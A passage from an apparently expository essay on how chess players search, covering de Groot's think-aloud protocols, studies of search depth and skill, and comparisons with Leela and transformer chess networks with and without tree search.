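Meanwhile the player may have become less ambitious. A puzzle has a fixed goal, but players in a game decide for themselves what counts as good enough. After twelve minutes, they may be glad to accept a small advantage that disappointed them after three.

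The Dutch master Lodewijk Prins spent 18 minutes on position A and kept returning to Bxd5. In the graph below, each row is an episode, the moves alternate between White and Black, and a dot marks each episode that starts with Bxd5.

```
1    Ne4
2  ● Bxd5
3    Bh6
4  ● Bxd5 – Bxd5 or exd5 – Ng4 – Nxg4 – Bxe7    White is better
5  ● Bxd5                                       (no line given)
6    Qh3 – Qxd4                                 loses a pawn
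7  ● Bxd5 – Bxd5 – Ng4 – Bc4                    unclear
8    b4 – Nxc3 – Rxc3 – Bb5                     unpleasant
9  ● Bxd5 – Bxd5 – Ng4 – Bc4 – Bxf6             threatens mate
```

Prins mentioned Bxd5 in episode 2 and first calculated it in episode 4, where it looked good. In episode 7 he noticed a reply he had missed: Black's bishop can go to c4, where it attacks White's queen and a rook. Prins found this hard to calculate and considered another move, but that was worse. In episode 9 he returned to Bxd5 and checked only whether the bishop move was really a problem. He saw that White could ignore the attack on the queen and take the knight on f6, which threatens mate. He then played Bxd5.

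De Groot counts nine episodes, five candidate moves, one immediate return to a candidate (episode 5) and three non-immediate returns (episodes 4, 7 and 9). The lines in episodes 4 and 9 are both five plies long, but by episode 9 Prins had found an answer to a dangerous reply. De Groot's term "progressive deepening" covers this kind of widening as well as following a line further.

Prins picked the best move, but his argument for it was incomplete. He gave little attention to Black's best reply, which was to recapture with the pawn, and he missed the simple exchanges that win material if the bishop recaptures instead.

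This was the first session of the series, and de Groot had told Prins he could fill in his thoughts afterwards. Gobet left the protocol out of his comparisons because the procedure was different. The extra comments are still useful. Prins explained that he would not have needed to work out all the lines after Bxd5 if Bh6 had turned out to be even stronger.

Gobet's study of 48 Swiss players, which used position A, includes a protocol in which a player analyses the wrong move more and more deeply. The player, an expert rated 2001, first mentioned the pawn move b4 in episode 6 as part of a general plan, without considering a reply, and in episode 12 followed it for nine plies. The player also looked at a queen move twice in a row, leaving out Black's reply the first time and including one the second. After 13 minutes and 12 episodes, the player chose b4, which Gobet gave one point out of five.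 The player never considered Bxd5 as a first move, although the capture came up later in several lines. Returning to a move can correct a judgement about it, but only if the player has already considered it as a candidate.

### Why players return to the same moves

According to De Groot, players use this method because it saves effort. A player who analysed the first candidate move completely might spend ten minutes on it, only to find that the second wins at once. Looking briefly at several moves first shows which ones are worth analysing in depth.

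Another reason may be how players imagine positions that are not on the board, in what psychologists call the mind's eye. In the 1890s, the French psychologist Alfred Binet studied blindfold players, who play without seeing the board. According to de Groot, Binet found that they have a rough, abstract idea of the position and keep reconstructing the details as they need them, rather than seeing a complete picture with coloured pieces and squares.

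If players imagine future positions in the same way, they can probably keep only about one line in mind at a time. To compare two lines, they have to work through the first, remember the verdict, and then build up the second from the position on the board. A verdict such as "good unless the bishop goes to c4" is much easier to remember than the whole position, and the player can use it to decide where to look next time.

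Strong players may find the rebuilding easier. Gobet suggests that they know whole sequences of moves that go with familiar patterns and can play through several plies in the mind's eye with little conscious search. In his view, the slots in a template also make it easier to update the imagined position after each move.

De Groot argued that players do not return to a move simply because they have forgotten what they found. If they did, weaker players should return most, but some of them hardly did so at all. C. Roodzant, the Dutch women's champion of 1938, considered nine candidates for position A in 28 minutes and never went back to one after leaving it. Gobet's results fit this argument less well. His masters went back to an abandoned move only about once each, while players two levels below them did so nearly four times. The number of returns is therefore weak evidence about memory. Players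 like Prins come back with something new, which is better evidence against simple forgetting.

Calculating one move can also lead a player to another, even when the calculation is faulty. After briefly considering three other moves in position A, the grandmaster Reuben Fine looked at a rook move. He imagined Black's queen taking a pawn in reply, then considered Bxd5 for White on the third ply. The line didn't work, and Fine had overlooked a much better move for White in it. A moment later he considered playing Bxd5 at once, checked Black's three ways of recapturing, and correctly chose it.

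### How chess programs deepen a search

The Chessprogramming wiki's *Adriaan de Groot* page treats iterative deepening and progressive deepening as two names for the same idea. Both restart from the current position, but programs and people do this quite differently.

With iterative deepening, a program first searches all lines to a depth of one ply, except for those it can safely skip. It then starts over and searches to two plies, then three, and so on until time runs out. The repetition adds little work. With 30 legal moves in each position, the first two rounds produce 30 + 900 = 930 final positions and the third produces 27,000, so the earlier rounds add only about 3%. The program always has a move ready, and it can start each new round with the moves that did best in the last one, which lets it skip more of the others.

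Prins did not search to a fixed depth or give his candidate moves equal attention. He spent five of his nine episodes on Bxd5 and considered several other moves only briefly. He also changed the question he was trying to answer from one episode to the next, whereas a program in its basic form searches for the best move at each new depth.

The tree search in the full Leela engine is closer to what players do, since it returns most often to the moves that look best and follows some lines much further than others. But it uses the same formula every time to choose which line to explore. When Leela plays without search, it can't go back to the start, so any change in the move it favors has to happen between one layer and the next.

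### What thinking aloud leaves out

A protocol contains only part of what a player thought. De Groot notes that some steps never become conscious, some go by too quickly to report, and some are hard to put into words. In Prins's fifth episode, for example, the protocol records only that he went over Bxd5 again. Players may also keep quiet about mistakes. Savielly Tartakower, a grandmaster and chess journalist, began one session with polished remarks about the battle on the board that committed him to nothing. De Groot thought Tartakower had put more effort into the wording than into the problem.

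Talking aloud may also change the thinking. Most players told de Groot that it slowed them down, partly because they had to name every move and square. He also suspected that it made them more systematic than usual. Euwe hardly minded talking and found his protocols typical of how he thought during a game, but the grandmaster Salo Flohr found talking very difficult and kept falling silent. The record may therefore be better for players who already think in an orderly, verbal way.

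Gobet's study shows that the main counts don't depend much on de Groot's handwritten notes. Gobet taped his players, who averaged 10.2 episodes and 4.8 candidate moves on position A, compared with 8.9 and 4.7 for the 14 of de Groot's players he used for comparison. This doesn't settle whether talking alters thought, because neither study had players choose a move in silence. It is also hard to tell from speech whether players follow one line at a time, because they could describe only one at a time even if they were considering two at once.

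Recognition is especially hard to study this way because it can be over before the player starts to speak. To address this, de Groot gave players 10 or 15 seconds of silence in eight of the sessions, then asked what they had noticed. One club player had already seen that White's pieces were aiming at a weakened king and had briefly considered Bh6 followed by a sacrifice. Such reports show what players noticed but not how they noticed it.

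De Groot found fewer than ten exclamations like "Aha" in all his material and concluded that sudden inspiration plays a minor role in chess. He also pointed out, however, that experts are less likely than beginners to be surprised by their own discoveries. A strong player may recognise a good move without surprise and start calculating it. When Alekhine asked himself which moves in position A were worth considering, the first he named was Bxd5. He explained why it was strong, but not why he had thought of it.

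## How deeply strong players search

In de Groot's protocols, the grandmasters examined about as many positions as a group of weaker players and followed their lines about as far. This became the study's best-known result, and writers often repeat it as a claim about masters and amateurs. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *In Memoriam* for de Groot, he compared masters with amateurs and concluded that masters do not necessarily think more "deeply".

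Merim Bilalić, Peter McLeod and Gobet objected in 2008 that this misreports the study. De Groot compared grandmasters with players who were already strong, so we cannot tell from his result whether either group searches deeper than an ordinary club player.

### Grandmasters against strong players

De Groot's weaker group consisted mainly of experts, who would be rated about 2000 to 2200 today. *Measuring Chess Experts' Single-Use Sequence Knowledge* (Chassy and Gobet, 2011) gives an average rating of 1500 and a standard deviation of 200 points. An expert rated 2100 is therefore three standard deviations above average. If ratings follow a bell curve, only about one rated player in 700 is rated that high or higher.

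The table shows the results for position A, including those from Gobet's 48 Swiss players. The longest line is the furthest ahead a player looked at any point. Mean depth is the average of the longest lines from each episode. Both are in plies.

| Study | Players | Positions examined | Mean depth | Longest line | Candidate moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| De Groot | Grandmasters (5) | 35 | 5.4 | 6.8 | 4.2 |
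| | Masters (2) | 93 | 5.3 | 13.0 | 8.0 |
| | Experts (5) | 31 | 4.8 | 6.6 | 3.4 |
| | Club players (2) | 43 | 3.5 | 5.5 | 6.0 |
| Gobet | Masters (12) | 58 | 5.0 | 9.1 | 3.2 |
| | Experts (12) | 58 | 4.6 | 8.9 | 4.8 |
| | Class A (12) | 57 | 3.7 | 9.0 | 6.5 |
| | Class B (12) | 34 | 2.9 | 6.1 | 4.8 |

The grandmasters' longest lines were only 0.2 plies longer than the experts', but the grandmasters chose much better moves, averaging 4.8 out of 5 compared with 2.6 for the experts. They also chose them about three minutes faster. In this position, at least, their advantage came from something other than the amount they calculated.

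De Groot never calculated mean depth. Holding later estimated it by dividing the number of positions by the number of episodes, which overestimates depth when a line branches. If a player considers one move, two replies to it and an answer to each reply, the episode contains five positions but is only three plies deep.

Holding's main objection, that de Groot had too few players to detect a difference, is fair. With five players in each group and scores this spread out, the difference in mean depth would have to be about 1.6 plies to be statistically significant. The actual difference was 0.6. De Groot's data are compatible with no difference, but also with one that would matter over a whole game.

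### Depth below master level

In 1981, Neil Charness tested weaker players, rated from 1284 to 2004, giving them up to ten minutes per position. He found that mean search depth increased by about half a ply for every 200 Elo points, and the length of the longest line by about 1.5 plies. At that rate, mean depth would increase by a little under two plies across this range.

The strongest of these players had only just reached expert level, where de Groot's comparison started. Charness suggested that both results could be right if search depth increases up to about expert level and then stops increasing, perhaps because strong players come to search in much the same way.

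Gobet tested players in this range and the one above it, with twelve at each of four levels, including masters rated up to 2450. Mean depth increased by about 0.6 plies per 200 rating points, close to Charness's figure, but only the difference between masters and class B players was statistically significant. The length of the longest lines did not differ reliably between levels. One class A player followed a line for 23 plies, while no master went beyond 14.

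Gobet set out in advance what search-based and pattern-recognition theories would each predict. If masters win by searching more, they should examine more positions and search deeper. They did search deeper on average, but they examined no more positions than experts or class A players. If they win by recognising good moves, they should consider fewer candidate moves, return to the same one more often, jump between candidates less and orient themselves sooner. The results were in the predicted direction on all four measures. Masters took 1.1 minutes to orient themselves, for example, compared with 4.2 for class B players. But the reliable differences were mostly between masters and class players. Experts did not differ significantly from any other group on any measure.

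Gobet also checked how much of the masters' advantage could be explained by search depth. Ratings explained 29% of the variation in the quality of the chosen moves. When he removed the effects of mean depth, the longest line and the number of positions, ratings still explained 18%. Deeper search is therefore associated with better moves, but strong players also have an advantage that isn't captured by these measures. The percentages are rough because each player chose only one move in one position.

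### Do the best players search less?

In 1990, the psychologist Pertti Saariluoma found that the amount of search rose with skill and then fell among the strongest players he tested. He gave players tactical positions with a limit of ten minutes. Those rated around 2200 searched the most, examining 52 positions on average, while an international master and a grandmaster examined only 23. Search depth also rose and then fell, from 5.1 "moves" to 3.6.

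Gobet, who reports these figures, does not say whether a move means one ply or two. A depth of 5.1 would be almost the same as the Swiss masters' average if moves are plies, but about ten plies if they are full moves, far deeper than in the other studies of that period. The curve has the same shape either way, but the numbers should not be combined with those from other studies. The drop at the highest skill level also seems to rest on just two players. De Groot's figures show a similar drop, from 93 positions for masters to 35 for grandmasters, but they include only two masters.

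Guillermo Campitelli suspected that the positions were too easy for such strong players. In position A, a player can establish that White is winning without following any line further than nine plies, so a grandmaster has no reason to search deeper.

For *Cognitive and neuronal bases of expertise* (2003), Campitelli gave three harder positions to a grandmaster, an international master, an expert and a class B player. The players had 30 minutes for each position and thought aloud. One position was de Groot's position C, which has no single solution. The others were an endgame that calls mainly for a wide search and a middlegame that calls mainly for a deep one. Campitelli told the players that the endgame and the middlegame each had a unique solution.

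The table gives the mean depth in plies, with the number of positions examined in brackets.

| Player | Position C | Endgame | Middlegame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grandmaster | 4.8 (310) | 8.5 (313) | 19.0 (487) |
| International master | 7.3 (374) | 7.9 (385) | 16.3 (456) |
| Expert | 4.6 (144) | 10.2 (186) | 7.2 (128) |
| Class B player | 3.0 (90) | 2.7 (86) | not available |

The two masters examined at least 310 positions on every problem, whereas nobody in Gobet's study examined more than 177 on position A. In the middlegame, the grandmaster followed one line for 39 plies. The international master spent the full half hour on a single candidate move and examined 456 positions after it.

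The effect of skill on depth is less clear than Campitelli's averages suggest. The grandmaster's reported average of 13.8 plies leaves out position C. With all three positions included, it is 10.8, almost the same as the international master's 10.5, and Campitelli's estimate that mean depth increases by 2.4 plies per 200 Elo points falls to about 2.0. Because of a technical problem, Campitelli also had no class B data for the middlegame, the position in which both masters searched deepest. In the two positions with data from everyone, the averages are 6.7 plies for the grandmaster, 7.6 for the international master, 7.4 for the expert and 2.8 for the class B player. The class B player clearly searched less deeply than the others, but both masters searched deeper than the expert only when the middlegame is included.

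The players differed more consistently in the number of positions they examined. On every problem, each master examined between 1.7 and 3.8 times as many as the expert. But there was only one player at each level, so any of these differences could partly reflect personal style.

Campitelli and Gobet (2004) published what appear to be the same experiments and concluded that earlier research had "vastly underestimated" how much experts are able to search. They argued that strong players adapt, relying on recognition when a position is simple or time is short, and calculating extensively when the position is hard and they have enough time. In support of this, the grandmaster's mean depth varied from 4.8 to 19.0 plies depending on the position. Russek et al. (2025) similarly found that players think longer about positions in which more computation is more beneficial.

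### Estimating depth without asking players to talk

All the figures so far depend on what players said aloud. Another approach is to build a program that searches, adjust it until it makes the same choices as a particular person, and then measure how far ahead the program looks. This is very difficult in chess because an individual's moves are hard to predict. Van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023) therefore used a simpler game in *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*. Two players take turns placing pieces on a 4-by-9 board, and the first to get four in a row wins. The game still has about 10¹⁶ possible positions, so nobody can memorise it.

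The model estimates the value of a position by adding up weighted patterns of pieces. It then builds a tree of possible continuations, always extending the line that currently looks best for both sides. In one illustration, Black has two moves, and the one that looks better at first has an estimated value of 2.3. The model evaluates three replies by White, one of which lowers that value to 0.3, and then compares this move with the other before choosing which line to extend next. De Groot's players did much the same when they dropped a candidate move after finding a strong reply.

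The model also makes human mistakes. It discards moves that look bad at first glance, so it can miss a winning line that begins with one. Its estimates contain random noise and sometimes leave out a pattern. Van Opheusden and colleagues fitted the strength of these effects, along with the weights and the size of the tree, to each person's moves. They defined planning depth as the length of the principal variation in the fitted model's tree.

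The model predicted about 41% of the moves it had not been fitted to, far more than chance. It also did reasonably well on other kinds of data that were not used to fit it. Players tended to take longer where its search tree was larger (a correlation of 0.35), and the squares it searched resembled the ones they looked at (0.54). Thirty observers who knew the game were right only 55% of the time when they tried to tell its play from people's.

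In the main experiment, 30 people played five sessions against computer opponents. Their estimated planning depth rose by about a quarter of a ply per session, from a little over five plies to about six. They also overlooked fewer patterns, but the weights they gave to the patterns did not improve. Of the 90 Elo points they gained between the first session and the last, van Opheusden and colleagues attribute 36 to deeper planning and 46 to better attention. In a separate dataset, 1,000 users of a mobile app showed a similar increase in depth over their first 100 games, and their weights improved as well.

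The increase in search depth with practice is better established than the depth itself. Players reported looking less far ahead than the model did. One reason is that the model stops searching at random, often well after its choice is clear. A version that stops once the decision is unlikely to change gives lower depths, but they still increase with practice. Noise in the model also adds up along a line, so its plan for the fifth ply is much vaguer than its plan for the first.

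A more serious worry is that players might learn to recognise patterns missing from the model. They would then find good moves without looking further ahead, but the model might fit those moves with a deeper search. Van Opheusden and colleagues showed that their method does not confuse depth with the weights of patterns included in the model, and that the result holds for several versions of the model. They acknowledge they cannot rule out patterns nobody has thought of.

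The people in these experiments were also experts only compared with beginners. They had practised for a few hours, while a chess master has practised for thousands. The results are good evidence that people start to plan further ahead as they learn a game, which agrees with Charness's findings on weaker chess players. However, they have little bearing on how masters differ from grandmasters. In *Searching for answers*, a commentary on the study, Gobet and Waters (2023) also point out that the game is relatively simple.

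### Why the figures disagree

The choice of position has a larger effect on search than any skill difference that researchers have found on position A. But it cannot fully explain how much players search, because Campitelli's players searched far more than de Groot's when both groups were given position C. In de Groot's study, Euwe, a former world champion, examined 25 positions in 7 minutes and looked at most six plies ahead, and Tartakower examined 45 in 15 minutes. Campitelli's grandmaster examined 310 in 30 minutes and looked as far as 17 plies ahead, even though Euwe was the stronger player.

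Part of the gap may come from how the researchers ran the sessions. De Groot took notes by hand, while Campitelli used a tape recorder and encouraged players to name exact squares. De Groot also had to remind two of the five players on this position to behave as they would in a tournament, and Campitelli doubts that they tried as hard as his own players.

Strong players may also search faster than they used to. In *Expertise in complex decision making*, Connors, Burns and Campitelli (2011) repeated de Groot's think-aloud procedure on two positions with 22 players, including six grandmasters and five international masters. The grandmasters and international masters searched faster than the experts and class A players, and both groups were much faster than players in earlier studies. Connors and colleagues still concluded that their findings supported de Groot's overall view of expertise.

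A time limit restricts how many positions players can examine, which makes it hard to see how much further a strong player could search. Gobet's masters examined about five positions a minute, so a ten-minute limit would allow them around 50, as many as Saariluoma's most extensive searchers examined. A longer limit helps only if the position gives players a reason to use the extra time. Gobet allowed 30 minutes for position A, but his masters took 11 on average.

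Results also depend on how researchers measure depth. The expert who settled on the pawn move b4 in Gobet's study looked at most nine plies ahead, but had a mean depth of only 3.7 because about half of the twelve episodes consisted of a single move. A player can raise the mean by mentioning fewer moves in passing. This may partly explain why the masters, who considered the fewest candidates, had the highest mean depth without having longer lines than the experts.

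Counts of positions have a similar problem, because a player who goes through a line three times adds to the count each time. When Campitelli removed the repeats, the grandmaster's average fell from 370 positions to 182 and the class B player's from 88 to 59. The difference between them is still large, but more than half of the positions in the grandmaster's original count were repeats.

Whether strong players search more widely also depends on how breadth is defined. Holding believed that they search wider as well as deeper. They do not if breadth means the number of candidate moves, since the masters in the Swiss study considered only about three, fewer than any other group. But Campitelli's two masters, who considered few first moves but many continuations, each followed about 43 different branches per position, compared with about 20 for the other two players.

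The general claim that grandmasters search no deeper than amateurs is therefore wrong. Class B players search less deeply than experts in both Gobet's and Campitelli's data. Above expert level, search depth differs little or not at all on a position like de Groot's, but it may differ greatly when the position rewards a long calculation. The main evidence for this larger difference is Campitelli's study, which is very small.

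### Recognition inside the search

Holding saw these differences as evidence against chunking theory, which he thought reduced chess skill to remembering patterns. In his own theory, SEEK (search, evaluation, knowledge), players choose moves by searching and judging the resulting positions, guided by general knowledge of the game. In *Pattern Recognition Makes Search Possible* (1998), Gobet and Simon replied that he had misread chunking theory. Chase and Simon had described a master choosing a move as "engaged in a forward search through some kind of problem space".

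On their account, patterns suggest the later moves of a line as well as the first. When the player imagines making a move, the new position has patterns of its own, which suggest the opponent's reply, and so on. A player could find the knight sacrifice on g6 this way. The cornered king suggests the check, the capture opens the h-file, and the open file suggests the rook's mate. The player has then looked three plies ahead by recognising a pattern at each step.

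A player who knows more patterns can search deeper with the same effort because they have fewer moves to consider at each ply. Suppose a player can examine about 60 positions. If three moves seem worth considering at every ply, searching three plies takes 3 + 9 + 27 = 39 positions, and a fourth would take another 81. If patterns narrow the choice to two moves, the player can search five plies with about the same effort (2 + 4 + 8 + 16 + 32 = 62). Real players do not search this evenly, but being slightly more selective still lets them search deeper without examining more positions. The results for the Swiss masters and class A players are consistent with this, because the two groups examined almost the same number of positions but differed in mean depth by 1.3 plies.

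Patterns can also make deep search unnecessary. A template includes a judgement of who stands better, so a master can stop searching when they reach a familiar type of position. Gobet thinks the class A player searched 23 plies deep because they lacked such judgements. That player could assess the result only after reaching a very simple endgame.

Gobet uses these two effects to explain the inverted U. Players may learn which moves go with a pattern before they learn to evaluate it reliably. They would then search deeper as they approached master level, and need to search less later as their judgement improved. This is possible, but it makes the theory hard to test. If strong players search more, their knowledge of moves can explain it, and if they search less, their knowledge of evaluations can, so the theory can accommodate almost any result unless each kind of knowledge is measured independently.

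Gobet's 1997 paper, *A pattern-recognition theory of search in expert problem solving*, makes a more definite prediction, using a computer model to simulate the search of players who know different numbers of chunks. Average depth increases with the number of chunks, but each additional chunk adds less than the one before. Campitelli thought his own results contradicted this because depth seemed to rise linearly with rating. With the grandmaster's average corrected to 10.8 plies, depth does rise less steeply towards the top, though four players are too few to establish the shape of the curve.

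The theory also requires players to keep an imagined position clear enough to recognise patterns in it. Campitelli tested this with the same four players. They saw a position on a screen and read a series of moves, but the pieces on the screen did not move. At intervals they had to name the piece that would be on a given square after those moves. The grandmaster was right 84% of the time, the international master 68%, the expert 43% and the class B player 24%. When Campitelli replaced the pieces with abstract shapes that moved at random, the scores fell to between 20% and 34%. The masters' ability to follow moves mentally thus depended heavily on knowing chess. Van Opheusden and colleagues similarly found that stronger players were better at reconstructing the patterns that matter in their game. They suggest that seeing these patterns more clearly lets players evaluate more positions in the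 same time and so plan further ahead.

Familiar patterns can also misdirect a search. Saariluoma gave masters positions with two forced checkmates, a short but unusual one and a longer but familiar one. They usually chose the longer one. A search that examined all lines to the same depth would have found the short mate first.

The best evidence that knowledge itself makes players search deeper comes from *Specialization effect and its influence on memory and problem solving*, which tested experts on positions from openings they specialise in and from openings they do not play. In familiar positions, they solved problems about as well as players rated 200 points higher. They also searched more deeply and less broadly than in unfamiliar positions. Because the same players took part in both conditions, a better memory or a general talent for calculation cannot explain the difference.

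## What extra thinking adds for players, engines and language models

Another way to separate recognition from search is to limit the time available for search. A strong player with only a few seconds per move is the closest human counterpart to a network that chooses a move after one forward pass. If hurrying makes the player only slightly weaker, recognition might seem to account for most of the player's skill.

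### Playing with less time

Tournament players usually have two or three minutes per move, whereas blitz players have about four seconds. Calderwood, Klein and Crandall compared moves from both kinds of game in *Time Pressure, Skill, and Move Quality in Chess* (1988). Move quality dropped less in blitz for masters than for class B players.

In *The Roles of Recognition Processes and Look-Ahead Search*, Gobet and Simon (1996) studied another kind of time pressure, exhibitions in which world champion Garry Kasparov played about half a dozen strong opponents at once. Kasparov had much less time per move than in a tournament, but his results corresponded to a rating only about 100 points below his normal one. Gobet and Simon concluded that recognition contributes far more than look-ahead to skill at this level.

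*The Effects of Speed on Skilled Chess Performance* (Burns, 2004) reports that blitz results accounted for up to 81% of the variation in players' ordinary ratings, although blitz allows less than 5% of the usual time. But *Visualization, Pattern Recognition, and Forward Search* (Chabris and Hearst, 2003) reports that a chess program found more mistakes in grandmasters' fast games than in their slow ones.

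These findings are compatible because a rating only compares players with each other. Suppose three players are rated 2000, 2200 and 2400, and hurrying makes each of them 300 points weaker. When they play blitz against each other, the gaps between them stay the same, so their results would predict their ordinary ratings perfectly, even though calculation adds 300 points to each player's strength. The correlation Burns found could arise simply because practice improves both recognition and calculation. A program that counts mistakes applies the same standard to fast and slow games, so it can detect a decline that all players share.

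Kasparov's opponents were not under the same time pressure, so this objection doesn't apply to the exhibitions. But a loss of 100 points is not trivial, since a player rated 100 points higher than an opponent should score about 64%. Fast play also reduces calculation without eliminating it, and Kasparov could spend more of his time on the boards where it mattered. On Gobet and Simon's own theory, recognition helps a player think of the later moves of a line as well as the first, so a grandmaster might see several plies ahead in a few seconds.

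Average move quality can also hide how much calculation matters, because one bad move can lose a game. A player might blunder once in 200 moves with time to calculate and once in 100 without. Losing that time would lower the proportion of sound moves only from 99.5% to 99%, but it would raise the chance of at least one blunder in a 40-move game from 18% to 33%.

### First choices and final choices

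A more direct test, in Moxley and colleagues' (2012) *The Role of Intuition and Deliberative Thinking in Experts' Superior Tactical Decision-Making*, compared the first move each player mentioned while thinking aloud with the move they eventually chose. Both the experts, whose average rating was 2194, and a weaker group of tournament players chose better moves after deliberating.

*When do expert decision makers trust their intuition?* (2022) describes a similar experiment that also included much stronger players. The 34 participants, most of them from a European university championship, were ten masters rated 2400 or above, 14 experts rated 2000 to 2399, and ten weaker players. They had 15 seconds to write down a move, 45 seconds to list candidate moves, and then four minutes to calculate. They could then keep or change their first choice. Two grandmasters consulted Stockfish and scored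 each move from 1 for a blunder to 5 for the best move.

With the extra time, the average score rose from 3.05 to 3.36. The gain came from the experts and the weaker players, while the masters' first choices were as good as their final ones. The extra time helped mainly in the two tactical positions, where the solution is a specific sequence of moves. It made no reliable difference in the two positions that required a long-term plan.

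The masters also tended to put their best candidate first on the list. The other groups' lists showed no such order, though many of these players wrote down too few moves for a good test. The masters listed slightly more candidates on average (3.6, against 3.0 for the experts and 2.8 for the weaker players). The difference was not statistically significant, but it goes against the idea that masters think of one good move and stop.

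It is too early to conclude that masters gain nothing from extra thinking, because the study had only ten masters and four positions, and the evidence that extra time helped them less than the others was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.07). The masters' average score was 3.75, so they had room to improve. Writing down a first choice may have made them reluctant to abandon it, or four minutes of calculation may not reveal much more than 15 seconds in these positions. Campitelli's two masters, who had half an hour for harder positions, examined hundreds of continuations.

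### When players stop to think

If extra time helps only in some positions, a good player should save it for those. Russek, Acosta-Kane and colleagues (2025), in *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation*, tested whether players do this, using 12.5 million Lichess games. They left out the first 14 plies of each game, which players often know by heart.

For each position, they had Stockfish choose a move after searching one ply and again after searching 15. They treated the deeper search as the truth and defined the benefit of computation as

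Δ*U* = *U*(best move after deep search) − *U*(best move after shallow search),

where *U* is the chance of winning after that move according to the deep search. In one of their examples, the shallow search takes a pawn with the queen. The deep search shows that the queen was needed to defend the king, and that the opponent can now sacrifice a rook and force checkmate. The right move offers an exchange of queens instead, so thinking is worth a great deal here. When both searches choose the same move, Δ*U* is zero.

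Players spent longer on positions with a higher Δ*U* at all 11 time limits. As Δ*U* went from 0 to 0.4, average thinking time rose by about 6.7 seconds in games with ten minutes per player and by about two thirds of a second in one-minute games. The relationship was somewhat stronger among better players, but Russek and colleagues call the difference modest. Even for strong players, the correlation between thinking time and Δ*U* within a game was weak, roughly 0.1 to 0.2.

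One reason may be that players can't know what they will find before they look. A player may have to think hard only to confirm that the first idea was right. Russek and colleagues also calculated an *expected* benefit. They treated the shallow value of each of the five most promising moves as an uncertain estimate and calculated how much a player could expect to gain by resolving the uncertainty. The expected benefit is high when two moves have similar but very uncertain values, and low when one move is clearly ahead. This measure predicted thinking time better than Δ*U* did. It also predicted longer thinking in positions where the first idea turned out to be correct.

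The calculation still gives the imaginary player some help, because it sets each move's uncertainty from the gap between its shallow and deep values, which a real player could only estimate from experience. The study suggests that players have a reasonable sense of when a position is treacherous, but doesn't explain where that sense comes from. Recognition is an obvious candidate, since a familiar warning sign could prompt a player to start calculating without supplying the answer.

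Thinking also uses up time on the clock. Russek and colleagues estimated how much this lowers a player's chance of winning from how often players with different amounts of time left went on to win. Losing a few seconds matters little when a player has plenty of time, but a lot when time has nearly run out. An ideal player who weighed this loss against Δ*U* would think longer when more was at stake, but by smaller and smaller increases, and real players show the same pattern. However, real players are slowest in the middle of the game, when the ideal player would already have started to speed up. Russek and colleagues suspect that this is because people have often decided on their early moves in advance.

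In one forward pass, Leela's network does the same amount of computation for every position. Monroe and colleagues put this at 7.6 billion arithmetic operations for their newest Leela network.

### Strength with and without search

Even so, one forward pass per legal move is enough for strong play. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) used Stockfish to evaluate every legal move in every position from ten million human games, about 15 billion moves in all. They trained a transformer with 270 million parameters to predict these evaluations. The program runs the network once for each legal move and plays the move with the highest predicted value. It reached a blitz rating of 2895 against humans on Lichess, which is grandmaster level.

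The network did have some help in positions that were already won. The training data gave every forced mate a value of 100%, whether it took three moves or five, and the network has no record of its previous move. It could therefore switch from one winning plan to another without completing either. When the network rated its top five moves above 99%, the program used Stockfish to confirm this and to choose among them.

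Ruoss and colleagues also entered their network in a tournament against AlphaZero and Leela, each with and without tree search. The Leela network was T82, which the look-ahead studies also used. Ruoss and colleagues describe it as convolutional, but it is a transformer. The table adds the newest Leela network from Monroe and colleagues, who used nearly the same method and matched their scale to the earlier one.

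| Network | Top move of the policy head | Best value after one ply | Tree search with 400 simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1777 | 1992 | 2470 |
| Leela T82 | 2292 | 2418 | 2858 |
| Leela with Chessformer (2026) | 2374 | 2466 | not given |

Trying each legal move and comparing the values adds 126 points for T82 and 92 for the newer network. Leela Chess Zero's *How well do Lc0 networks compare to the greatest transformer network* (2024) estimates the usual difference at about 150 points, based on the project's own tests with difficult puzzles. Part of the gain comes from extra computation, because comparing all the legal moves takes about 20 or 30 forward passes for each move played.

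Tree search adds far more. With 400 simulations, T82 gains 566 Elo points, enough to score about 96% against the same network without search. On the 10,000 puzzles that Ruoss and colleagues used, search raises the share it solves from 88.6% to 99.6%. Search can even find solutions that the network's middle layers rate highly but its final layers rate lower.

The puzzle scores are limited evidence of look-ahead. A puzzle counts as solved only if the program plays the whole sequence correctly, but the program receives the new position after each reply and chooses again. It could solve a five-ply puzzle by finding three good moves one at a time, without representing the third when it plays the first.

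Leela's 566 points and Kasparov's 100 measure different things, so they don't show that search matters more to Leela than to a grandmaster. Leela without search gets only one forward pass, whereas a hurried grandmaster still calculates a little. Even when not hurried, a grandmaster searches only dozens or hundreds of positions, many of them repeats, so there is less search to lose. A fairer comparison would need human players who did not calculate at all, and no time limit can guarantee that.

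A better network remains useful when search is available. Monroe and colleagues compared the new network with an older convolutional one of nearly the same size. Without search, the new network was 278 Elo points stronger when each played its policy head's top move. In the full engine, it was still over 100 points stronger at all three time limits. In a similar test, 14 months of work on Stockfish gained about 46 points. Search seems to make up for some of the older network's weaknesses, though Elo gaps also tend to shrink between very strong engines because so many of their games are draws.

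A network can't take longer over a hard position, but its designers can give it more layers, and so more steps to work in. Ruoss and colleagues trained small networks with the same number of parameters but different numbers of layers. The network with two layers solved 55% of their test puzzles and the one with four solved only 41%, while those with eight, 16 and 32 layers solved 80%, 81% and 80%. More layers therefore help up to a point, though not steadily. The extra layers might let the network follow a line further, but they could equally help it recognise more complicated patterns.

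### One network, several ratings

Published ratings for Leela without search range from about 2100 to more than 2600, which would be the gap between a good club player and a grandmaster if all the ratings were on one scale. Part of the confusion arises because Jenner and colleagues, in their main text, attribute the higher figure to the network they studied. It belongs to an account that used a slightly smaller network. They expected their own network to be a little stronger, so its size can't explain why Sandmann and colleagues measured much lower ratings on the same site.

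The choice of opponents may explain much more. Ruoss and colleagues' network was rated 2895 against people but only 2299 against other programs. They suggest that people resign lost games while programs play on, which gives the network time to lose its advantage. Programs may also punish its occasional tactical mistakes more severely. People and programs rarely play each other on Lichess, so a rating of 2300 may represent a different playing strength in each group.

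The tournament ratings are all based on the lower of these two figures. Ruoss and colleagues set their scale by fixing their own network at 2299, its rating against programs, which put T82 at 2292. Sandmann and colleagues then used 2292 as the reference point for the tournament in which they rated T82 at 2268. If T82's rating rose as much against people as the other network's did, it would be well above 2600.

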